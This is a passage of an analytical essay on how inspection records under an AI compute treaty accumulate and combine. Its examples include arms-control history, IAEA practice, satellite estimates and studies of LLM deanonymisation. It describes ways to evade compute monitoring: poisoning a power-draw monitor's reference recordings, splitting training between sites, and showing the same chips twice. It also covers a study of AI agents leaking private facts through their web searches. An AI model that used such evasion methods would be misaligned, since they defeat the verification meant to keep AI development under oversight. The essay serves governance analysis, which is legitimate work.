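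The search provably works if the answers are true and the quantity does not change. At one question per visit, ten questions would take two and a half years, and the number of chips on a run would have changed many times by then. A slow search is more dangerous for things that rarely change, such as the capacity of the site's power supply.

Inspectors may be able to choose questions even when the main threshold is fixed. Baker and colleagues' step-by-step response to ambiguous evidence lets each question depend on the previous answer. Under the gateway proposal, the inspecting party could demand, as often as it liked, that the inspected party support any stored fingerprint with the original data. A secure facility would check the data without showing it to inspectors, but they could still target records from, say, the nights before a product launch. They have little need to target records,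 because Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 records picked at random would detect misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96 percent probability, however many records the site keeps.

A limit on the number of answers per visit also protects less than it appears to, because it starts over at each visit. Software that Apple used to collect data from its customers' computers had the same weakness. Apple added random noise to the data and capped the privacy loss, a measure of how much the data can reveal about one person. According to *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), the loss for each item was only 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day. The possible loss was therefore 16 times the number of days since the customer had agreed to take part. Ten answers per visit to Site 1 would likewise permit 400 over the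 ten years. Those answers could reveal less than the maximum, since an answer that everyone expects reveals very little.

### What inspectors learn by returning

An inspector on a first visit cannot tell which details are unusual. After several years of visits, the inspector knows how many guards normally stand at the gate and which halls are usually noisy, and will notice when something changes.

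Technical monitoring depends on the same kind of familiarity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a monitor that measures the electric current flowing to a chip and compares it with reference recordings of declared work. Similarly, in a proposal for nuclear disarmament, inspectors check a warhead against the template of a known one, and the hard part is proving that the template is authentic. An operator who hid training in the reference recordings could cause the monitor to classify similar training as declared work. In one test, training that made up 7 percent of the reference data was enough to hide the same kind of training later.

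The verifier must therefore control the recording and make sure that the operator cannot train a model during it. An honest site then has to let a rival record its ordinary work under supervision, and that recording may be more useful to the rival than any later reading.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An alarm does not prove a violation, but it triggers an investigation. If Site 1 were complying and each visit had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 40 visits would be 33 percent. The inspected party should expect to give inspectors more access at some point, even if it never cheats.

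### Votkinsk and Magna

The best record of inspectors who stayed for years comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each country could station inspectors at one of the other's former missile plants, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency. American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned missiles.

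Both governments expected spying. The FBI's director selected the American agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. Hercules was a particular worry because it also made motors for the MX and Trident 2 missiles, which the treaty did not cover (Los Angeles Times, 1987). It trained all its employees in security before the inspectors arrived, according to the history's chapter on the two plants, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online.

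Soviet inspectors could examine every vehicle leaving the monitored plant, where 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. That is more than 20,000 movements a year, enough to show how busy the plant was and when it was quiet. The inspectors checked large loads against a rod of fixed length, based on the first stage of a Pershing II. The rod showed only whether a load was longer than the rod. In December 1989 the two governments agreed to shorten the limit from 3.68 to 3.25 meters, but individual inspectors could not vary it to work out a load's length. However, they also carried a tape measure, which could have given them the exact length.

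The factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the longer-range SS-25, which it allowed. To tell them apart, the Americans wanted to X-ray departing missiles and measure the second stage with a machine called CargoScan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, Soviet officials objected to several things in February 1990, including the storage of data on magnetic tape. They may have objected to the tape because analysts could return to old images later.

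In March, the Soviets moved three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the factory agreeing on changes to the equipment and procedures, and the X-ray machine was running by the end of the month. It took a diplomatic crisis, but the two rivals were able to limit how inspectors used the machine without making it useless.

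The Americans did collect collateral information at Votkinsk. The INF Treaty entitled them to check that no SS-20 left, but each SS-25 also had to pass them, so they could count a missile that the treaty did not restrict. That count became relevant to judging compliance with START, a treaty on long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START until December 2009, and Brookings, an American think tank, judged that their presence had given the United States a good count of Russia's mobile missiles. A Republican Senate aide told The Washington Times (2009) that American estimates had been "radically bad" before START and other treaties helped the United States understand its adversary better.

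The inspectors also learned things that had nothing to do with missiles. Phyllis Sanders, the Americans' nurse at Votkinsk, needed to know what medical care was available nearby, so she spent much of her time studying Russian hospitals and writing down her opinions of them. The inspectors lived on about 2.5 acres and could leave only under escort, after asking a day in advance. If they could learn this much under such restrictions, inspectors at Site 1 would learn things too. But notes on hospitals and a count of missiles reveal far less than the secrets the mosaic argument predicts inspectors could reconstruct.

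Russia eventually refused to continue. A military source quoted by SpaceDaily complained that round-the-clock monitoring was not "fair or balanced" because the United States had no factory making mobile missiles for Russians to watch. The complaint was not about how much the Americans had learned. A post on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog predicted that some people would argue that more than 15 years of data had reduced the need for inspectors. Critics of the withdrawal worried about how many missiles Russia would build next, which old counts could not show. But the Americans kept what they had learned. If Site 1's owner ended inspections after eight years, the rival would still have 32 reports on file.

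## How records from several facilities combine

After one quarter, an inspecting party with access to 20 facilities already has 20 reports, which form 190 pairs. Inspectors who compare two sites' reports can learn things that neither report contains. They also need to make some of these comparisons, because a state can hide certain violations from anyone who checks each site alone.

### Subtraction

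Suppose the agreement lets each state keep one site's chip count out of the inspection reports. One state uses this exception for Site 20, which it says serves banks, and inspectors there receive only a pass or fail result. The state has declared that it owns 1,000,000 AI chips. Inspectors count the chips at the other 19 sites and get 880,000. Site 20 must therefore hold 120,000 chips, more than Site 1, and the inspecting party may doubt that banks need so many.

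Blurring the 19 counts would do little to hide the size of Site 20. If each count were typically off by 2 percent, and the 18 sites other than Site 1 were equal in size, the errors would partly cancel and the sum would be off by only about 4,200 chips. The inspecting party would still know Site 20's size to within about 3.5 percent. Rounding the national total would protect the site better. If the state rounded it to the nearest 100,000, Site 20 could hold anywhere from 70,000 to 170,000 chips.

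But inspectors need the exact total to find missing chips. If they could also count Site 20 and found only 90,000 chips there, they would know that 30,000 were somewhere else. A hidden cluster of that size could reach the treaty's threshold in about 96 days. Inspectors could miss those 30,000 chips if the total were rounded. They could also miss them because of the exception for Site 20, since the state could always say that the missing chips were there.

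### Linking

Inspectors link two sites when they recognize the same thing in the records of both. One matching serial number is enough. If a chip listed at Site 3 in the winter turns up at Site 7 in the summer, the two sites probably share an owner or a project. If thousands of chips move the same way every time Site 3 receives a new chip model, the inspecting party also learns that the state gives Site 3 its best equipment.

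Other links are weaker. Suppose every site upgrades its network once in each three-year period, in a quarter chosen at random. Each pair of sites then has a 1 in 12 chance of upgrading in the same quarter, so about 16 of the 190 pairs would match by luck, and a single match means very little. Three matches in nine years would be much stronger evidence of a link, because the chance that any of the 190 pairs would do this by luck is only about 1 in 10. Even then, both sites might have bought the same new product when it came out. An inspector who meets the same network engineer at both sites has better evidence that the sites work together.

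Linking also matters for compliance, because inspectors check compliance at one facility at a time and a developer might split a run between two. At the speeds assumed for Site 1, a site with 20,000 chips can perform about 6.3 × 10^25 operations in a quarter, well under the threshold of 10^26. Two such sites with a fast enough connection could together perform about 1.3 × 10^26. Each would pass its own inspection, and an inspector would have reason to add their totals only if they knew the sites were working together.

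Asking whether the two sites trained a model together can expose lawful work. If they had trained one with 9 × 10^25 operations, the state would not have had to declare the run, but an honest answer to the inspectors would reveal a joint project just below the limit and a connection between the sites that can support it.

### Comparison

When two sites differ in only one respect, comparing their results shows the effect of that difference. For example, Sites 8 and 9 might use the same chips for the same kind of work, but only Site 9 has a new type of network equipment. If Site 8 reaches 40 percent of peak speed and Site 9 reaches 44 percent, a competitor who sees both figures learns that the equipment may be worth buying, even though neither site has disclosed how well it works.

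The random error that protected Site 1's efficiency gives less protection when a rival can combine reports from several facilities. With an error of about 4 percentage points in each report, the difference between two single reports would be off by nearly 6 points, and the rival could conclude nothing. But if ten of the 20 sites had the new equipment and ten did not, a single year would produce 40 reports on each kind. Their averages would show the difference to within about 0.9 points, as accurately as ten years of reports from Sites 8 and 9 alone.

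But real sites rarely differ in only one respect. If the state sent the new equipment to its best engineers first, the rival would mistake some of the effect of the engineers' skill for an effect of the equipment, and no number of reports would correct this error.

Inspectors also compare sites to decide what is normal. If 19 sites draw about the same power per chip-hour of declared work and another draws 15 percent more, inspectors have a reason to look harder at that one. They could not tell from its records alone that anything was unusual.

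### Elimination

The inspecting party may be able to locate a secret program without seeing any trace of it. Suppose the inspecting party's spies have established that the state trains models for its armed forces at one of the 20 declared sites, but not which one. If inspectors see enough at 19 sites to rule each of them out, the program must be at Site 20, even if the only result they received from Site 20 was a pass. The judge in *Halkin* worried that someone could draw a similar inference from the messages the NSA had missed.

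The conclusion depends on whether the list of possibilities includes every place the program could be. Suppose that all 20 sites are equally likely at first, ignoring any suspicion raised by the exception for Site 20. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of missing the program when they visit the right site, then after they visit the other 19 sites and find nothing, the probability that it is at Site 20 is about 34 percent. If there was also an initial 30 percent chance that the program was in an undeclared building, the probability falls to about 9 percent.

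A treaty that works well strengthens the inference. If inspectors could show that undeclared buildings were unlikely, reducing that initial 30 percent to 5, the probability for Site 20 would rise from 9 to about 25 percent. An honest state that helps prove its list of sites is complete therefore also makes it easier for its rival to find what is on the list.

### How the IAEA combines its records

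The IAEA makes such comparisons routinely. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes "State evaluation", in which the agency's safeguards department assesses each state's compliance roughly once a year. States declare what they have, and inspectors collect their own data at the sites. The agency adds information from open sources, its own databases and what states volunteer about other states. Analysts then check all of this for consistency, so a state that makes a false declaration also has to deceive the inspectors and hope that no other state has evidence against it.

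The agency routinely uses subtraction to detect loss or diversion of nuclear material. Each facility must list its material by type, quantity, form and location, and the agency compares these lists with what inspectors find. It also links records through a database called the Open Source Information System, which collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other items twice a day and labels each with the country, facility and stage of nuclear fuel production it concerns. Analysts responsible for particular countries confirm or discard the entries.

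The IAEA has good reason to look beyond individual sites. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the agency's earlier system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites. Baker, who later led the RAND working paper, knew of no major failure of the strengthened system, though one could have gone undiscovered. The old system's known failures are strong evidence that inspectors can check every declared site properly and still miss the most serious violation.

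Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each. A public database of open-source information about AI models and hardware would be the easiest to set up, because researchers could build the database without any government's permission. Developers could also volunteer more information, such as summaries of how much computation they use. The least feasible of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail is a "Hardware Inventory Report", a complete list of a data center's chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Only an authority with the power to demand such lists could collect them. Krawec recommends that verifiers combine open sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party checks such as inspections, as the IAEA does.

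The hardware reports would be confidential, which Krawec thinks might make companies more willing to take part. Confidentiality would keep a company's inventory from the public and its competitors. But the central authority would hold the inventory of every site, and its staff could subtract, link and compare the records. The risk to the inspected party would therefore depend heavily on who the staff were.

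### New START

The most detailed shared record of two rivals' weapons came from New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a database that listed the missiles, launchers and bombers at each facility and the number of warheads on each deployed missile. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each country had to mark every missile and bomber it owned with a permanent unique identifier. When a missile or bomber moved between facilities, its owner had to update the database.

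Each country could check this record with up to 18 inspections a year, up to ten at missile, submarine and bomber bases and up to eight at places such as storage and repair facilities. Inspectors could read the identifiers from a spot that their escort chose, and check that the items at a site matched the database. This made it riskier to hide undeclared missiles among declared ones. Eighteen visits were too few to count the whole force, and Morić and Korda (2025) point out in *Inspections without Inspectors* that the number was a political judgment about how much checking was enough.

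New START's data exchanges revealed far more than its inspections did. In 2012 the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* said that the exchanges gave a "very detailed picture" of both countries' forces, which inspections helped to confirm. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections since 2011 and exchanged 21,727 notifications, or about 66 for every inspection. If an AI treaty copied this design, the inspected party could halve the number of visits and still disclose most of the same information in its declarations.

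The combined records from START remained useful after the treaty ended. The Congressional Research Service says that under START the two countries could follow weapons throughout their service lives and draw a comprehensive picture of each other's forces. Inspectors also gained useful information about weapons, facilities and procedures that was not directly related to the treaty's limits. Both countries kept the data when START expired in 2009. They used the last START figures as the starting point for its replacement, New START, so they did not need a new round of baseline inspections.

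During the debate over New START, some critics asked whether it would tell Russia too much about American forces, but the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. Rivals will therefore sometimes accept a very full exchange of records. The treaty is weaker evidence that they would do so for AI, because most of what its database showed was what the treaty was intended to reveal, namely where the weapons were and how many there were. Most of the work in an AI data center would have nothing to do with the treaty being verified. Records of how a laboratory uses its chips could also help a competitor use its own, whereas a missile's identifier doesn't help anyone build the missile.

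The negotiators did treat some kinds of record as more sensitive than others. According to the American government's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*, either country could publish the total numbers of deployed weapons and warheads, but needed the other's agreement to publish identifiers, geographic coordinates or site diagrams covered by the treaty. Totals are safer to publish when outsiders lack the figures for individual sites, though the treaty partners themselves had both.

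Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and both countries then stopped exchanging data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and in August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that nothing had replaced it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, without the data the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

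### Finding a hidden cluster

A state could try to hide 10,000 chips in an undeclared building and cover the shortfall by showing inspectors another 10,000 chips twice, at Site 10 in January and at Site 11 in February. It would truck the chips overnight between the two inspections. Each site would have the right number of chips when inspectors arrived, and the national total would also look right.

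Checking a sample of serial numbers would probably not expose this. If each site appeared to hold 50,000 chips and inspectors read 299 random serial numbers at each, they would have only about a 30 percent chance of seeing any chip twice. Comparing the two sites' complete registers would reveal every duplicate, as long as the numbers were genuine. Critics of New START raised the problem of false serial numbers, because Russia supplied the list of its own missiles' numbers. Inspectors could also avoid counting chips twice by counting them at all the sites on the same day, but this would take 20 teams and interrupt work everywhere at once.

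Besides finding duplicates, inspectors who hold all the registers can see which sites exchange equipment and which get new models first, and can estimate how quickly chips wear out under different kinds of work. If 15,000 chips leave the registers of other sites during a year and none reappears, inspectors might reasonably ask whether the state has built a secret cluster. The state might reply that it sent them to Site 20, which is lawful, but that would confirm that Site 20 is growing and by how much. If it refused to reply, the inspecting party would have to treat a lawful secret as a possible violation.

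The state cannot solve this by being honest, because a lawful secret leaves the same gap in the records as a hidden cluster. Software might compare the registers and report only unexplained gaps, which would keep the other details private, but someone would still have to explain those gaps.

### Facilities that host several companies

Many companies rent space or computing power in data centers they do not own. Krawec's proposal would let a data center's operator submit the hardware report, so the operator might declare a tenant company's equipment.

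A company in a shared building can also lose a secret because of what another company says. Suppose companies A and B share Site 2, which has 60,000 chips, and A alone uses Site 7, which has 50,000. Company A announces that it has a total of 90,000 chips at the two sites. It must therefore have 40,000 of the chips at Site 2, which leaves 20,000 for B. Company B has disclosed nothing, and A may not have realized that it was revealing anything about B.

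B cannot protect itself by refusing to cooperate either, since a refusal would draw attention to its hall. A treaty could have the operator give one answer for the whole building, which would conceal each company's share. But if the building failed, the inspectors would have to identify the company responsible, and the innocent ones would probably have to open their records to clear themselves. The inspectors would again be working by elimination, which would expose everyone at the site except perhaps the violator, who has the most reason to refuse.

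### Inspectors who pool their notes

If several states send inspectors, the inspected party has to consider what they could learn together. Suppose two allies divide the 20 sites equally. Each has reports from ten sites, which form 45 pairs, so working separately they could compare 90 pairs. If they pool their reports, they can compare all 190. More than half of the possible comparisons therefore depend on the allies sharing reports, which the inspected party would probably never hear about, even if the treaty forbade it.

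Allies can also average out random error faster by pooling their figures. If five allies each received a separately blurred figure for Site 1's efficiency, together they would learn as much in one quarter as a single state would in five quarterly visits. The inspected party could prevent this by giving all five the same blurred figure. This defence would fail if one ally obtained a second version by rewording the question, as users of TableBuilder could.

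Pooling information can be a proper part of verification, as it is at the IAEA, where states regularly tell the agency what they know about other states. A treaty on AI would need something similar. If one ally inspected Site 10 and another inspected Site 11, neither could detect that the same chips had been shown at both sites without the other's register. An inspected party that insisted on keeping the allies' notes apart would be protecting its lawful secrets, but a state moving 10,000 chips between sites to deceive inspectors would insist on the same thing.

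## Adding public papers, satellite images and supply-chain data

An inspecting party can add to its records without help from any ally, because satellites photograph large data centers, local governments publish permits, chip makers report their sales, and AI laboratories publish papers. Some of what an inspector reports will therefore already be known, while other facts will matter only when combined with a photograph or a paper.

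### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the size of data centers from the outside. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then search satellite images for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

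The researchers count the cooling units and their fans. They then estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the cooling capacity roughly indicates how much power the computers can draw. The researchers divide that power by what each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, to estimate the number of chips.

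Suppose each chip at Site 1 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI usually multiplies that by 1.74 to account for the surrounding equipment, which gives about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 chips would need about 122 megawatts. An outsider would work backwards from the cooling fans to estimate the number of chips.

The product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, the errors have been smaller. When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow listed in a permit implied about 212. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on such reference figures, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy. Overall,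 Epoch AI judges that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Site 1, that would mean a range of about 71,000 to 140,000 chips, not counting uncertainty about which type of chip the site uses.

Misidentifying a machine can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious fans outside.

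Permits help catch such mistakes. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the applications may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on different evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The type of chip is harder to establish. Epoch AI usually infers it from estimates of which company owns which chips, and assumes that chips enter service about three months after their sale. Sales data also give the researchers a rough idea of how many chips they have missed, but not where those chips are. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

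*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) compares images of two sites with what companies and officials had said about them. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's method.

The first site was a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

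Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, although the company's permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Epoch AI estimated the site's power capacity at between about 200 and 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300 megawatts.

Outsiders are therefore fairly good at checking construction and much worse at seeing what happens afterwards. A finished data center changes little from above, and a full parking lot shows only that staff are probably at work. Ordinary satellite images do not show chips or racks, though one taken at the right moment during construction may show where the racks will stand. Thermal images may help. A satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 meters, and the study's author thinks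 they could show heat from walls, chillers and substations. Nobody has yet shown how well such images reveal a site's workload.

### Estimating a training run

Outsiders can use these figures to estimate how much computation went into a particular AI model. The formula is the one behind the treaty's threshold:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization here means the same thing as efficiency in earlier examples. Suppose a company trains a model on all 100,000 chips at Site 1 for 90 days and publishes neither the chip count nor the length of the run. Outsiders know from data sheets that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. They estimate from satellite images that the site has 70,000 to 130,000 chips. They guess that the run took 60 to 120 days and that utilization was between 0.2 and 0.5.

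Multiplying all the low guesses gives 7 × 10^25 operations, and multiplying all the high ones gives 6.7 × 10^26, a ninefold range. If inspection records then establish that the run used 100,000 chips for 90 days, the range shrinks to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26, or 2.5-fold, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from utilization.

| | Outsiders alone | With inspection records |
|---|---|---|
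| Chips | 70,000 to 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 60 to 120 | 90 |
| Utilization | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Training compute (operations) | 7 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^26 | 1.6 to 3.9 × 10^26 |
| Model size, if the company followed a published recipe (parameters) | 0.8 to 2.4 trillion | 1.1 to 1.8 trillion |

Comparing only the extremes of the ranges makes the inspection look more revealing than it is. The true figure would be at the bottom of the ninefold range only if the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization were all as low as they could be. If the three vary independently, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80 percent of the possibilities spans a factor of 2.7 before the inspection and 2.1 after it. The inspection is therefore much more useful to a rival that wants to rule out the worst case than to one that only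 wants a good guess.

The inspection makes later disclosures more valuable. Suppose one of the company's engineers mentions at a conference that its large runs usually reach 35 to 45 percent of peak speed. Without inspection records, outsiders could use the remark to narrow their ninefold range to about fivefold. With the records, they could narrow the total to between 2.7 and 3.5 × 10^26, a factor of only 1.3. The engineer may not know that inspectors have already supplied the other two numbers.

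A rival can use published papers on scaling to estimate a model's size from the computation used to train it. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that a developer with a fixed amount of computation does best with about 20 tokens per parameter, a result they tested on a model called Chinchilla. Together, these rules imply that the total computation is about 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so a ninefold uncertainty about computation becomes only a threefold uncertainty about size. For the run at Site 1, outsiders would estimate 0.8 to 2.4 trillion parameters before the inspection and 1.1 to 1.8 trillion after it.

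That estimate would be right only if the company followed the recipe, and companies often don't. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest model. From that number and the recipe, an outsider would have guessed about 560 billion parameters, but the model had 405 billion, because Meta used nearly twice as much data per parameter as the recipe advises. A company that intends to serve many users has a reason to do this, since smaller models are cheaper to run. The simple rule also fails for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Scaling papers are therefore a much better guide to what a company could have built with a given amount of computation than to what it did build.

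### How inspections could improve outside estimates

An inspection report on one building can also help a rival interpret photographs of another. Epoch AI says it has obtained the true cooling capacity of a site only twice. An inspecting party with exact chip counts and power readings for 20 sites could compare each site's figures with satellite images of it and learn how the inspected state builds and runs its data centers. It could then apply that knowledge to buildings the treaty does not cover, such as a military computing center.

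How well this worked would depend on whether the errors were consistent across sites. If the state's operators all installed a third more cooling than they needed, 20 comparisons would reveal the habit and the rival could correct for it everywhere. If each operator chose differently, the rival would still have to guess how much spare cooling the next building had. The method also has a legitimate use, because better estimates of chip numbers from photographs would help the inspecting party look for undeclared clusters.

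Satellite images can also show changes in the months between visits. Suppose Site 1 has 250 chillers for its 100,000 chips, or 400 chips for each chiller, and a new image shows 75 more chillers. A rival would expect about 30,000 more chips, and could check the forecast at the next visit. If the inspections ended, the rival could keep using the ratio until the equipment changed. The ratio would mislead the rival if the operator installed the cooling a year before the chips, or replaced old chips with ones that use more power.

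Supply-chain records can do something similar for individual chips. If a treaty gave inspectors a list of serial numbers, and the chip maker was based in the inspecting party's country, the maker could look up each chip's original buyer. If a chip it had sold to a distributor in another country turned up at Site 1, that would reveal a route around export controls. Total sales would reveal much less. If a state declared a million chips and outside estimates suggested it had received 1.1 million, but those estimates could be wrong by 10 percent, the gap would be within the margin of error and would prove nothing.

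### Two attempts to assemble a secret

The United States has twice seen what people without access to classified material could learn about nuclear weapons. The first case was a deliberate test called the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory began in 1964 to find out how easily one more country could develop the bomb. The laboratory paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb using only unclassified information, with some computing and technical support.

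By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design. Fulton called it workable in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memo. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, a weapons designer at Livermore told them the device would have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to material such as plutonium, not scientific knowledge.

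Doubts remain about the Nth Country Experiment, partly because so much of the evidence is secret. Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) included a critique of the design by two experts, Eby and Germain, but the government removed so much of it that the Nuclear Museum calls the nature of their criticisms ambiguous. Nobody built the device, and Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8* (2012) points out that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the fissile material, shaping the parts and assembling them without a fatal accident.

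When the Energy Department released part of the report in 1995, it withheld the entire list of publications the physicists had read, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Everything on the list was unclassified, so the department was treating the selection itself as sensitive, which is the reasoning behind classification by compilation. A list that would save a weapons program months of library research is worth protecting even if every publication on it is public.

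The second case involved Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance who set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public material, interviewed scientists and toured weapons plants. When *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, prepared to publish his article in 1979, the government sued to stop it. In *United States v. The Progressive*, government lawyers argued that even public facts could become dangerous enough to suppress when combined.

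Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He found that some of the article's important ideas were not public, so he did not have to rely on the argument about combining facts. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one at home. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article, and no appeals court ruled on the government's argument.

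Both cases support the claim that capable people can infer closely guarded technical ideas from scattered sources. They are weak evidence about inspections, because the secret was how a kind of weapon works. Physics is the same in every country, so an American library could contain the information needed to design a workable bomb, but no library records what the 6,000 unexplained chips at Site 1 are for. The cases are more comparable to AI training methods, which a rival might work out from papers. Even then, the rival would still need chips to use the method, much as a government with a bomb design still needs plutonium.

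Neither case shows how much access to a facility adds. The Nth Country physicists used no inspection reports, and there was no second team with the same library plus reports from a weapons plant. Morland did tour plants, so his case is closer to an inspection, but nobody measured how much he learned from the tours and how much from reading. These are also only two cases, and failed attempts seldom become well known.

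By suing, the government told every reader that Morland had got something important right, much as refusing to admit inspectors can suggest that a site has a secret room.

### What language models can do with stored records

Morland had to read his sources himself, but an inspecting party could give all 800 reports to a language model, together with every paper, permit and satellite image it could find. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much the model might infer, though none of them used inspection records.

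In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify anonymous people. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts and mixed them into a pool of about 89,000. Language models then summarized what each person had revealed, searched for similar profiles and reasoned about the best candidates. The system guessed only when it was confident enough for 99 percent of its guesses to be right, and it found 45.1 percent of the matches. An older statistical method, which compared details such as employers and cities, found 0.1 percent.

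This is the best evidence that old records can become more revealing. Both methods were applied to the same posts, but the models could use details that the older method ignored. Inspection reports could become more revealing in the same way, so it matters how long a treaty lets the inspecting party keep them.

Lermen and colleagues also measured how matching improves as small facts accumulate. They took people who discussed films in several Reddit communities, split each person's comments into two profiles, and had the system match the profiles using only film reviews. At a setting where 90 percent of its guesses were right, the system found 3.1 percent of the matches when the two profiles had one film in common and 48.1 percent when they had ten or more.

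In another test, they split each person's comments by date into two halves a year apart and asked the system to match the earlier half to the later one among 10,000 candidates. It matched about a third of the people with 99 percent precision. Interests and habits evidently last long enough to link records from different years.

The results would apply best to staff interviews, which an AI treaty might well include. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 in which the scientists discussed past research, and gave them to an AI agent that could search the web. The researchers judged that the agent identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, and it made no identification in the other 22 interviews, but they could not fully verify the matches. Scientists are unusually easy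 to find because they publish their work, and a technician who repairs cooling pumps would probably be harder to identify. But the people a rival would most like to identify at Site 1 are researchers who publish.

The figures for forum users probably overstate the danger to a facility. Many of these people had made their identities public, and they had written far more than a report with a few numbers would contain. A treaty would also name most of the sites it covered, so there would be nothing to identify. The comparison is closer if the treaty uses a code name to hide a site. Lermen and colleagues found more matches when there were fewer candidates. At 90 percent precision, they found 68.3 percent of matches among 1,000 accounts, compared with 55.2 percent among 89,000. A code name that could belong to only 20 facilities would give very little protection.

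Inspectors who use AI to investigate a site could also leak its secrets to somebody else. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that answered questions using both a company's synthetic private documents and the public web. A second model saw only the agent's web searches, in order, and tried to infer what the private documents contained. In one example, an agent revealed a shop's growth rate by searching repeatedly for its growth in 2020 and then for something connected with the figure 15 percent.

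When the agent was a small model, the observer learned at least part of a private fact in 34.0 percent of tasks. When the researchers trained the agent only to answer more accurately, the rate rose to 51.8 percent, partly because it searched more. Training it to protect privacy as well reduced the rate to 6.5 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger observer found more leaks. On a smaller set of tasks, it found them in 14.3 percent of the privacy-trained agent's work, compared with 7.3 percent for the original observer. Gurung and colleagues describe the design as a stress test because their observer saw every search.

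An inspector's agent would face the same problem if it checked interviewees against their publications and social media, as Baker and colleagues propose. The search company, and anyone with access to its records, would learn from each search whom the inspectors had met and what they doubted. Information about the inspected party might thus reach a country that had never signed the treaty.

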